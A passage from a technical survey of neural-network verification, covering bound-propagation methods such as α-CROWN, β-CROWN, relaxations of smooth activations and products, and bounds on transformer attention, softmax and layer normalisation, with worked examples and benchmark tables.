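where L is the linear lower bound that CROWN's backward pass produces with slopes α. The dual-norm formula gives the inner minimum. Automatic differentiation then gives its gradient with respect to α, and projected gradient ascent updates the slopes. In their experiments, the program took 100 steps for the first bound and up to 10 for each subproblem in branch-and-bound.

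The best slope depends on the target. In Example A, the best slope for the first neuron is 0.5 when bounding the sum of the two ReLUs, but 0 when computing a lower bound on the first neuron alone. For that lower bound, a slope of 0 gives 0, whereas 0.5 gives −0.75. Programs can therefore keep separate slopes for different targets. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes an implementation that has one set of slopes for each layer where a backward pass starts, and separate sets for lower and upper bounds.

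With fixed preactivation bounds, every choice of slopes corresponds to a feasible dual solution of the triangle program. α-CROWN's lower bound therefore can't exceed the program's optimal value, and it equals that value with the best slopes. Gradient ascent may not find those slopes because the problem is not jointly concave in the slopes of several layers.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining loss of precision to the boxes. If the preactivations of one layer could take any values in their box, the best slopes would give the exact minimum of a weighted sum of that layer's ReLUs. But the box usually contains combinations that the network can't produce, such as (2, 2) in Example B.

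### Tuning the intermediate bounds as well

*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that all the dual methods above need intermediate bounds as input. α-CROWN can improve these bounds during the search, because it computes them with backward passes that have their own slopes. It can then give tighter final bounds than a linear program that uses the original intermediate bounds.

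A small extension of Example A shows this. Add a neuron r = ReLU(f(x) − 0.5), and let the output be o = f(x) − r. Since f(x) is never below 0.75, the new neuron is always on and o is always 0.5. But CROWN's slopes only give f(x) ≥ 0, so the new neuron's preactivation bounds are [−0.5, 2] and the verifier treats it as unstable. Its chord is then 0.8f(x), and the triangle program gives

o ≥ f(x) − 0.8f(x) = 0.2f(x) ≥ 0.15.

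Tuning only the slopes of the final backward pass also reaches 0.15. If the program also tunes the slopes of the pass that bounds f(x) − 0.5, the new neuron's lower preactivation bound rises from −0.5 to 0.25, so the neuron becomes stable. The bound on o is then 0.5, which is exact.

A linear programming solver can't do this in a single run, because the triangle constraints would no longer be linear if l and u were variables. But after the search, we can build a new linear program from the improved intermediate bounds, and its value will be at least as high as α-CROWN's. In an example from Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN's bound quickly became tighter than the original linear program's, and the new program's bound was slightly tighter still.

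They also measured how much tuning helps branch-and-bound on CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the average time in seconds per property, with a one-hour limit. The first three columns are for the same network with increasingly hard properties, and the other two are for a wider network and a deeper one.

| Bounding method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
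| Untuned slopes, in batches | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| α-CROWN, one split at a time | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| α-CROWN, in batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |
| Lagrangian decomposition, in batches | 16 | 52 | 628 | 511 | 230 |

Using untuned slopes in large batches on a graphics processor was slightly slower than solving linear programs, because the bounds were too loose to settle the subproblems. α-CROWN was 2 to 10 times faster than solving linear programs, even without batches. Its advantage over Lagrangian decomposition was largest on the deep network, and the two methods were about equal on the hard properties.

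### Multipliers for splits

When branch-and-bound splits on a neuron, it assumes the neuron is on in one branch and off in the other. α-CROWN uses this assumption to make the neuron linear but ignores the restriction it places on the inputs. Xu and colleagues give the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], which is always 0. In the branch where the first neuron is off and the second is on, the output becomes −x and the lower bound is −1, although only x = 0 satisfies both assumptions.

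β-CROWN gives each split constraint a non-negative multiplier β, adds β times the constraint to the linear bound during the backward pass, and optimises β together with the slopes. In the example, β = 1 on the constraint x ≤ 0 turns −x into −x + x = 0, so the bound rises from −1 to 0.

### Shrinking intermediate bounds with linear constraints

Applying β-CROWN to every intermediate bound in every branch would take too much computation, because hidden neurons can outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. Verifiers therefore usually compute these bounds once and keep them fixed. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) tightens the bounds using linear constraints the verifier already has. These constraints come from splits and from output bounds that failed to prove the property on the whole input set.

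A bound that fails to prove a property on the whole box often still proves it for some of the inputs. In Example B, no choice of slopes can prove that g is below 2.2 on the original box, but the upper function x₁ + 2 proves it wherever x₁ < 0.2, so only x₁ in [0.2, 1] remains. On this smaller box, both preactivations lie in [−0.8, 2] instead of [−2, 2], and recomputing the chords lowers the upper bound from 3 to 2.57. The new upper function proves the property for x₁ < 0.74. Two more rounds lower the bound to 2.23 and then 2.02, which completes the proof.

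Zhou and colleagues call this kind of step relaxed clipping. For a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0 and an input with aᵢ > 0, the new upper limit is

xᵢ ≤ (−c − Σⱼ≠ᵢ min aⱼxⱼ)/aᵢ,

where each minimum is over the current box. A negative aᵢ gives a lower limit instead. The program then evaluates the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons on the smaller box, without new backward passes. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes about 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating the bounds again.

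Complete clipping uses the constraint directly for each selected neuron. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], a constraint requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and a neuron's lower function is 2x₁ + x₂. Over the original box its minimum is −3. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to [0, 1] × [0, 1] and raises the minimum to 0. Complete clipping adds a multiplier β and maximises

β − |2 − β| − |1 − β|.

The maximum is 1, at β = 2, and it equals the exact minimum under the constraint. The function is concave and has kinks only where a coefficient becomes zero, here at β = 1 and β = 2, so the program can sort the kinks and find the best one without gradient steps. If there are several constraints, it updates one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even with a limit of 10 iterations. The mean errors were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007.

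The next table gives the number of subproblems, in millions, and the total time on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box. Zhou and colleagues say the results without clipping come from the 2024 competition, so those times may reflect different hardware.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 (115 s) | 92.4 (99 s) | 5.3 (84 s) |
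| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 (281 s) | 3.1 (151 s) | 1.5 (169 s) |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 (1,581 s) | 2.7 (1,194 s) | 2.1 (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but on nn4sys it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping because each subproblem needed more work. It was faster on a harder problem, proving the stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor. Complete clipping took 22 hours, relaxed clipping took 58, and the verifier without clipping did not finish within three days. On a version with a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

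The gains were smaller on image classifiers, where the verifier splits on neurons. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on Tiny ImageNet.

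## Bounding smooth activations and products of variables

A curved function such as tanh needs a relaxation on every interval, whereas ReLU needs one only at unstable neurons. The backward pass works the same way for both, given one line that bounds the function from below and one that bounds it from above over the preactivation interval [l, u]. The method for finding these lines depends on how the function curves.

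### Convex functions

The graph of a convex function curves upwards, so it lies above each of its tangents and below the chord between its endpoints. For x² on [−1, 2], the chord through (−1, 1) and (2, 4) is x + 2. The tangent with the same slope touches the curve at the midpoint, x = 0.5, so

x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x + 2.

The vertical gap between the lines is 2.25. On a general interval [l, u], the chord is (l + u)x − lu and the parallel tangent is (l + u)x − (l + u)²/4, so the gap is (u − l)²/4. Halving the interval quarters the gap, but unlike with ReLU, splitting never removes it completely.

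The tangent may touch the curve at any point t, which gives the lower line 2tx − t². On this interval, the midpoint tangent gives only the bound x² ≥ −1.25, while the tangent at 0 gives x² ≥ 0. A program can therefore tune t just as it tunes a ReLU's lower slope. For a concave function, the chord is the lower line and the tangent is the upper one.

### S-shaped functions

The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and tanh are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. If the interval [l, u] lies on one side of zero, the chord and a tangent are enough. If it contains zero, the upper line depends on the point τ where a tangent drawn from the left endpoint touches the concave part. Under CROWN's rule, as described in *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), the upper line is that tangent if τ is less than u and the chord otherwise. The lower line comes from applying the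 same rule to −σ(−x) on [−u, −l].

A program can find τ by bisection. The tangent at a candidate point t has height σ(t) + (l − t)σ′(t) at the left endpoint l. Zhong and colleagues prove that this height increases with t for t ≥ 0 and equals σ(l) exactly once. For the interval [−2, 2], σ(l) is about 0.119. The tangent at t = 1 has height 0.141 at l, so τ is below 1. The tangent at t = 0.5 has height 0.035, so τ is above 0.5. Further steps give τ ≈ 0.917 and an upper line of about 0.204x + 0.527. When the search stops, the program should use the right-hand end of the remaining interval, because a tangent slightly to the left of τ falls below the curve near l.

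Every tangent point between τ and u gives a sound upper line, so this choice is tunable too.

### Sine and GELU

Sine changes curvature repeatedly. For intervals within [−π, π], Li and colleagues use a chord and a tangent if the interval lies on one side of zero, and two tangents if it contains zero. Wider intervals can contain several troughs. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) let the lower line touch the trough nearest the left or the right endpoint. Bisection finds the steepest sound tangent in each trough. The horizontal line at −1 touches both troughs, so a single parameter can move the line continuously from one of these tangents to the other.

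GELU, an activation common in language models, is xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside. Shi and colleagues treat GELU like an S-shaped function on an interval on one side of zero, because its curvature changes sign at most once there. If the interval contains zero, the upper line is the chord, and the lower line can be any tangent between the two that pass through the endpoints of the curve.

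### Which line is best?

One common criterion is to minimise the area between the line and the curve. Another is to make the line touch the curve at an endpoint, so that the neuron's computed range is exact. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the upper line 0.204x + 0.527 found above meets the first criterion, and the tangent at x = 2, about 0.105x + 0.671, meets the second.

As with the slopes for ReLU, neither choice is always better. If the output is σ(x), the endpoint tangent gives the exact maximum of 0.881 and the minimum-area line gives 0.935. But if the output is σ(x) − 0.2x, whose maximum is 0.531, the minimum-area line gives 0.535 and the endpoint tangent gives 0.861. The final bound depends on the line's height at the worst input after all terms are combined, and neither criterion depends on the other terms.

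Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give an example with two sigmoid neurons that have the preactivations from Example B, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The property requires a positive output, which minimum-area lines fail to prove because they give the range [−0.079, 6.073]. Endpoint tangents give [0.177, 5.817], which proves the property. Optimising the lines for the final output gives [0.307, 5.693], using a mix of the two kinds of line.

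They also compared two verifiers on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet, which minimises area, certified the larger average radius on 13 networks, and DeepCert, which uses a different rule for some intervals, did so on the other seven. The differences were below 3%.

Endpoint-exact lines are provably the best choice when all the first-layer weights on any one input have the same sign and all later weights are non-negative. Every neuron then reaches its maximum at the same input, where the upper lines are exact. Few ordinary networks meet these conditions. With one hidden layer, gradient search can find the best lines for any weights, but with more layers the problem is no longer convex.

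### Any slope, with the right offset

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, start from the slope instead of the tangent point. For any slope m, the line mx + b is a sound upper bound on f if

b = max { f(x) − mx : l ≤ x ≤ u }.

The maximum of f(x) − mx must lie at an endpoint or at a point where f′(x) = m. For the sigmoid, σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so f′(x) = m when σ(x) = ½ ± √(¼ − m). With m = 0.2, this gives x = ±0.962. On [−2, 2], the program evaluates σ(x) − 0.2x at these two points and the two endpoints, and finds the largest value, 0.531, at x = 0.962. The line 0.2x + 0.531 gives the exact maximum in the example above. Gradient steps can change m freely because recomputing the intercept with this formula after each step keeps the bound sound.

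If no formula gives the points where f′(x) = m, SLiR first encloses f between two piecewise linear functions, using a Lipschitz constant to prove the enclosure, much as DeepG does for rotated pixels. It does this once, before the gradient search, and then computes every offset from the endpoints of the linear pieces. SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. Its relaxations for a shared set of activation functions took 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

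*Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) uses a similar formula for the sigmoid alone. Its bounds were only marginally tighter than α-CROWN's, but the method was much faster. Loose preactivation bounds limited the gain in tightness, since even the best linear bound is loose over too wide an interval.

### Proving that a line is sound

Checking that a line bounds a smooth function is simpler than finding the line. The gap between an upper line and the function is smallest at an endpoint of the interval or where their slopes are equal. An S-shaped function has any given positive slope at no more than two points, so Zhong and colleagues need to check only four points, including the two endpoints.

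The check also catches rounding errors. The upper line 0.204x + 0.527 printed above fails at x = −2, where it equals 0.119 but the sigmoid is 0.1192. Raising the offset to 0.528 makes the line sound. For the same reason, an implementation must round upper lines up and lower lines down.

Zhong and colleagues use a version of the four-point check in PANDA, a system that lets a company prove robustness without revealing its network's weights. CROWN's search for the lines runs outside the cryptographic proof, which only has to cover the check.

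### Products of two variables

Some networks multiply two computed values, for example when one value controls how much of another passes through. Suppose x lies in [l₁, u₁] and y in [l₂, u₂]. Then x − l₁ and y − l₂ are both non-negative, and so is their product. Expanding (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0 gives the first line below, and the other three pairs of limits give the rest:

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂
xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂
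xy ≤ l₂x + u₁y − u₁l₂
xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂.

If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the McCormick planes bound the product xy from below by −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1, and from above by −x + y + 1 and x − y + 1. At the origin, these bounds allow any value from −1 to 1, although the product is 0.

A weighted average of the two lower planes or of the two upper planes is also sound, so Shi and colleagues tune the weights by gradient ascent. No choice of weights tightens the lower bound at the origin, because both lower planes equal −1 there, but splitting the range of x does. If x lies in [0, 1], one lower plane becomes −x and one upper plane becomes x, and both are exact at the origin. In general, the gap between the upper and lower bounds at the centre of the box is half the product of the two widths.

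### Maxima and division

Max pooling outputs the largest of several values. Since max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), a verifier can bound the maximum of two values using the linear bounds for ReLU, and it can handle longer lists two values at a time. If one value's lower bound is at least as high as every other value's upper bound, the maximum equals that value and needs no relaxation.

Division x/y is the product of x and 1/y. For positive y, 1/y is convex, so on [1, 2] it lies between 1.414 − 0.5y and 1.5 − 0.5y. McCormick planes then bound the product. The method gives no finite bound if the computed interval for y contains zero, which can happen when earlier bounds are loose, even if the true denominator never comes near zero. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights in a transformer, combines division with exponentials.

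### Bounding a composite function as a whole

Breaking a function into simple operations brings back the dependency problem. If a program treats x² on [−1, 2] as a product of two unrelated variables, averaging the lower McCormick planes gives a lower bound of x − 2.5 instead of x − 0.25, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds doubles.

*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) shows the same effect for Swish, xσ(x), on [−1.5, 5.5]. The library auto_LiRPA first bounds σ(x) and then the product, which gives the linear lower bound −0.15x − 0.495. At x = 5.5 this bound is −1.32, while Swish is about 5.48.

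The tool LinSyn needs only the definition of the function. Like DeepG, it fits a line to samples with a linear program and then shifts the line to allow for the values between samples. For an upper bound, a local search estimates how far the line must rise, and LinSyn adds a small margin. The solver dReal then tries to prove that the line is a valid bound by interval arithmetic, splitting the interval where necessary. If dReal fails, LinSyn raises the line by 10⁻⁶ and tries again. Computing a pair of bounds typically takes less than a hundredth of a second.

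The table shows each method's running time and the share of correctly classified test inputs it certified, out of 100 sampled per network. The last two networks are LSTMs, which process a sentence word by word and multiply activations together.

| Network | auto_LiRPA | LinSyn | auto_LiRPA time | LinSyn time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 76% | 15 s | 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% | 359 s | 814 s |
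| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% | 1,217 s | 1,163 s |
| LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% | 37 s | 1,074 s |
| LSTM, log-log | 16% | 82% | 1,072 s | 2,859 s |

LinSyn brought no improvement on the standard LSTM, whose products have the form σ(x)·tanh(y). The two factors depend on separate variables, so decomposing the product loses little information about how they are related.

LinSyn would have to repeat the proof for every new slope, which makes tuning slow. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) avoid this for functions of several variables, such as those describing how a vehicle moves. They start from a grid with an upper value at each point, chosen so that linear interpolation between the values stays above the function. For any slopes, subtracting the height of the sloping plane from the upper value at each grid point and taking the largest result gives a sound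 offset. Lower bounds work the same way.

### Choosing where to split

Branch-and-bound can split a ReLU at zero, but a curved function has no obvious splitting point. GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' method, computes good points in advance. For each pair of limits l and u on a fine grid, it finds the split that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, and stores that split in a table. The table affects only speed, since any splitting point is sound. Building a table took 49 to 112 seconds for the four activations below.

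The next table gives the number of CIFAR-10 problems proved, out of 100, at ε = 1/255. Shi and colleagues had already removed problems that plain CROWN could prove or an attack could refute. All four networks are described as 4 × 100, meaning four layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The new rule for choosing which neuron to split estimates the benefit of each split from stored linear bounds.

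| Activation | No splitting | Older neuron rule, midpoint | New neuron rule, midpoint | New neuron rule, stored points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

The choice of neuron mattered more than the choice of splitting point, except for GELU, where both helped by similar amounts. GenBaB also proved 22 of 23 properties of a network that plans the output of power plants, compared with 16 without splitting. An attack refuted the remaining property. The properties involve sines, squares and products.

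### Polynomial bounds

A curved bound can follow a function more closely than a line can. *BERN-NN-IBF* (Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues) bounds ReLU by polynomials. For an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u], its lower bound is 0, z or the quadratic z(z − l)/(u − l), whichever leaves the smallest area between the bound and ReLU. The quadratic is sound because it is convex and equals ReLU at l, 0 and u, so it lies on or below the chords joining those points, which make up the graph of ReLU.

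On [−2, 2], the quadratic is z(z + 2)/4, and a matching upper bound is (z + 2)²/8. In Example B these give

x₁ + (x₁² + x₂²)/2 ≤ g ≤ ((x₁ + 2)² + x₂²)/4,

so g lies in [−0.5, 2.5]. The upper bound improves on the 3 from the triangle relaxation, but the lower bound is worse than the 0 from two horizontal lines, even though the quadratic encloses a third of their area.

The range of a polynomial is difficult to find, so the method uses Bernstein form. In this form, the polynomial's value at each point of the interval is a weighted average of its coefficients, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. For z(z + 2)/4 on [−2, 2], the coefficients are 0, −1 and 2, which give the range [−1, 2], while the true range is [−0.25, 2].

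The main obstacle is the size of the polynomials. Each layer of quadratics doubles their degree, and a full table of their coefficients grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten inputs and degree 8 in each, the table has 9¹⁰ entries, or about 3.5 billion. BERN-NN-IBF stores the polynomials in a compact implicit form instead. Fatnassi and colleagues found that it was faster than their earlier tool and gave tighter bounds than the linear methods they compared it with.

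## Bounding attention and transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain a layer called attention. It multiplies computed values together, exponentiates and divides the results, and then multiplies again. The rules from the previous section can bound each operation separately. But separate bounds ignore how the quantities in each step depend on one another, and a language model repeats these steps in every layer.

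### One attention head

A transformer splits its input into K tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and stores a vector for each. An attention head lets every token collect information from the others. Affine maps turn the vector of each token j into a query qⱼ, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. For token i, the head then computes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d,
aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ),
oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ,

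where d is the length of a query. The scores sᵢⱼ measure how well token i's query matches each key. Softmax, the middle step, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the output oᵢ is a weighted average of the values. The layer adds this output to token i's vector, usually normalises the result, and passes it through a small feed-forward network.

Bounds on attention lose precision at the query-key products, the softmax and the multiplication by the values, and layer normalisation loosens them further.

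### Products of queries and keys

Each attention score is a sum of products of two computed numbers, and McCormick planes bound each product, two from below and two from above. CrownBaF, a verifier that Zhouxing Shi and others published in 2020, extended linear bounds to transformers. It uses one of the lower planes and one of the upper planes, and makes the same choice for every product.

A fixed choice of plane can give a loose bound when a token attends to itself, because its query and key then depend on the same vector. Suppose both equal a number x in [−1, 1], so their product is x². The two lower planes become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1. Each has a minimum of −3, which is worse than the −1 from plain intervals. Their average is the constant −1, and the true minimum is 0.

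Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the planes in a method called BuFFeT. For lower planes P₁ and P₂, the tightest bound is the larger of the two at each point:

max(P₁, P₂) = P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁).

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line of slope α makes this linear. The result, (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂, is the kind of weighted average that GenBaB already tuned. CrownBaF's plane is the case α = 0. The ReLU form lets a program reuse existing rules for choosing α.

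BuFFeT has two versions. The first, r-BuFFeT, applies DeepPoly's area rule to the range of P₂ − P₁. If a program computes this range from separate intervals for the query and the key, the range is always [−w, w], where w is the product of the two interval widths, and the two planes tie under the rule. The rule can select one plane only if the program finds a tighter range. The second version, o-BuFFeT, tunes all the slopes with gradient steps, as α-CROWN does.

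Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers on 140 tasks each. Each task was to find the largest ε at which the classifier provably keeps its answer when one word's embedding moves by up to ε in the ℓ1 norm. The methods performed about equally on classifiers with one layer. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified an ε up to 1.8 times CrownBaF's, and o-BuFFeT certified one up to 3.6 times CrownBaF's. On TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, the largest ratio to CrownBaF's ε was about 2.7. Typical gains were smaller. In a few cases r-BuFFeT did worse than CrownBaF, and o-BuFFeT did so once.

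For six-layer models on one of the two datasets, finding the largest ε took 11 seconds with CrownBaF, 13 with r-BuFFeT and 974 with o-BuFFeT. o-BuFFeT spends part of that time reaching CrownBaF's margin, because it starts from random slopes. In one example, this took about 600 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from CrownBaF's slopes instead.

Zonotopes can also bound the products. If x = ε₁, a program can enclose x² in 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ and get the exact range [0, 1]. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier with zonotope rules for dot products and softmax. Its multi-norm zonotopes also allow groups of noise terms that share an ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm bound, so they can represent a norm ball around a word's embedding without enclosing it in a box.

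DeepT certified radii 28 times larger on average than the best earlier method did. It was also the first verifier to certify transformers on long sentences in which any word may change to any of its synonyms. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT only with CrownBaF, so their results don't show whether it improves on DeepT.

### Softmax

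Take two tokens whose scores both lie in [0, ln 3]. The exponentials lie in [1, 3] and their sum in [2, 6]. Dividing these intervals gives [1/6, 3/2] for each weight, although no weight can exceed 1. This is the dependency problem again, because the numerator also appears in the denominator. Dividing both by exp(s₁) gives

a₁ = 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

Now each score appears only once. The difference s₂ − s₁ lies in [−ln 3, ln 3], so the exact range of a₁ is [1/4, 3/4].

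*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for bounding an attention weight with any number of tokens. A weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower limit and all the others are at their upper limits, and largest in the opposite case. These are the tightest possible bounds on a single weight when only a separate interval for each score is known.

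Real scores are rarely independent. If both scores in the example were always equal, each weight would be exactly 1/2. All of token i's scores share the query qᵢ, so a program can account for some of this dependence by bounding the difference qᵢ·(k₂ − k₁)/√d directly.

Some transformers replace softmax with sparsemax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) computed the maximum robustness of such networks exactly by solving mixed-integer programs with quadratic constraints. Their result doesn't apply to transformers that use softmax.

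### Multiplying by the values

Suppose the two tokens have the fixed values 2 and 4, and their attention weights a₁ and a₂ each lie in [1/4, 3/4]. Treating the weights as independent bounds the output 2a₁ + 4a₂ to [1.5, 4.5]. Because the weights add up to 1, the output equals 4 − 2a₁, which lies in [2.5, 3.5], a range a third as wide.

With three or more tokens, even this isn't exact. Suppose three scores lie in [0, ln 3] and the verifier needs a lower bound on 0·a₁ + 1·a₂ + 2·a₃. Each attention weight aᵢ then lies in [1/7, 3/5].

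- With independent weights, the bound is 1/7 + 2/7 = 0.429.
- If the weights must also add up to 1, the best choice is a₁ = 3/5, a₂ = 9/35 and a₃ = 1/7, and the bound rises to 0.543.
- The true minimum is 0.6. The weights in the previous line are impossible, because the exponentials lie between 1 and 3 and no weight can be less than a third of another.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find this minimum quickly. Let yⱼ = exp(sⱼ). The quantity to minimise is then Σcⱼyⱼ/Σyⱼ, a weighted average of the coefficients cⱼ. This average is monotone in each yⱼ when the others are fixed, so one end of that yⱼ's interval always gives a value at least as low as any point inside. The minimum therefore occurs at a corner of the box of scores.

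The program can find the minimum by checking only K + 1 of the box's 2ᴷ corners. Giving more weight to a coefficient below the average lowers the average, and giving more weight to one above it raises the average. At the minimum, every token with a coefficient below the average therefore has its highest score, and every token with one above it has its lowest. After sorting the coefficients, the program only has to try each possible dividing point. In the example, raising the scores of the first 0, 1, 2 or 3 tokens gives averages of 1, 0.6, 0.714 and 1, respectively, so the minimum is 0.6. Sorting takes on the order of K log K operations, and with running totals, each candidate takes little extra computation.

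In a full verifier, the coefficients depend on the values, which also vary with the input. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi replace each coefficient with a lower bound, which is sound because softmax weights are never negative. They tested the resulting verifier, Vertex-CROWN, on small networks that classify handwritten digits from image patches. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method certified.

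| Task | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large when the network only has to distinguish 0 from 1, but with ten digits, Vertex-CROWN still left almost 99% of images uncertified at ε = 0.03. Solving softmax exactly doesn't account for dependence between scores, or between scores and values. The method also minimises each token's output separately, so it can combine worst cases that no single input produces. In a tiny one-row test, the bounds on the values accounted for 0.157 of the total gap of 0.205.

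On some small attention blocks, Vertex-CROWN certified more cases than much slower methods. In one set of 24 trials, it certified 50% in 0.04 seconds each, while α-CROWN certified 25% in 1.8 seconds and branch-and-bound certified 29% in 395 seconds on average. On a block with a residual connection, however, α-CROWN certified more than Vertex-CROWN at ε = 0.03 (41% versus 34%).

Adding a feed-forward network after the attention layer reduced the benefit. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, computing both the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds and keeping the better one raised the certified share of all test images at ε = 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%. In a similar test on MNIST, computing both bounds took about ten times as long as CROWN alone, almost entirely because of the extra bounds on scores, values and later layers. All these networks have a single block, while language models stack many.

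### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by the standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each entry by learned constants. The division makes the output very sensitive to small input changes when the standard deviation can be close to zero. For a vector with two entries, normalisation turns any pair of unequal numbers into 1 and −1, so a tiny change that reverses their order flips both signs. Implementations add a small constant to the variance, which replaces this jump with a continuous but still very steep change.

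One solution is to change the network. The standard transformers in the BuFFeT tests subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

Zhang and colleagues keep the division and use what normalisation guarantees. Before rescaling, the d entries of a normalised vector z add up to 0 and their squares add up to at most d. The entries other than zₖ therefore add up to −zₖ, and their squares add up to at most d − zₖ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

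zₖ² ≤ (d − 1)(d − zₖ²), which gives |zₖ| ≤ √(d − 1).

This limit holds however loose the bounds were before the layer, so it stops errors from growing indefinitely. But the limit is wide. GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries, so each entry could be as large as 27.7, while the typical size is 1.

On a two-layer transformer with vectors of length 8, Zhang and colleagues measured the average width of the output bounds with and without these constraints. At ε = 0.1 the width was 4,481 without constraints, 8.3 with the normalisation limit, and 7.6 when they also required the softmax weights to add up to 1. At ε = 0.01 the normalisation limit made no difference, and the softmax constraint reduced the width from 1.10 to 0.70.

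### GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues apply their method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. They ask whether an attention head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when the embeddings of all tokens change slightly. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so they only need to prove that the top score stays above the others and don't need to bound the softmax itself.

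The score differences contain products of noise terms, which Zhang and colleagues store in polynomial zonotopes. They bound a squared term by [0, 1] and a product of two different noise terms by [−1, 1]. In the first layer, at ε = 0.001, their method certified 70.2% of cases, compared with 43.5% for CROWN. Attacks failed to change the top token in 72.7% of cases, so a tighter method could certify at most another 2.5 percentage points.

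They used this to re-examine two first-layer heads that earlier researchers had labelled duplicate-token heads because they attend to an earlier copy of the same word. At ε = 0.0005, one head was certified stable on all 60 sentences with a repeated name, and the other on only one.

Propagating the set step by step made the bounds useless for later layers and certified nothing on GPT-2's second layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace everything before a given layer with its linear approximation at the original input and add a remainder to cover the error. A valid remainder requires the largest change in the gradient anywhere in the input set. They estimate this maximum from 30 sampled points and multiply the estimate by a safety factor.

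The same idea extends to the next token that GPT-2 predicts. The linear approximation compares the predicted token with the other 19 leading candidates. For the remaining 50,237 tokens in the vocabulary, an estimate of the largest change in the model's final hidden vector bounds how far the scores can move. This estimate comes from 20 sampled perturbations, again with a safety factor.

| ε | Reported as certified | Not broken by attack |
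|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The safety factor does not make these results proofs. The largest change among 20 samples is a lower bound on the largest change in the set. Doubling it gives an upper bound only if the true maximum is at most twice the sampled one, which nobody has proved. An earlier version used a factor of 1.5, and attacks changed the predicted token in two cases the method had certified. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2.0, which removed both failures and lowered the rate at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. They found no further counterexamples.

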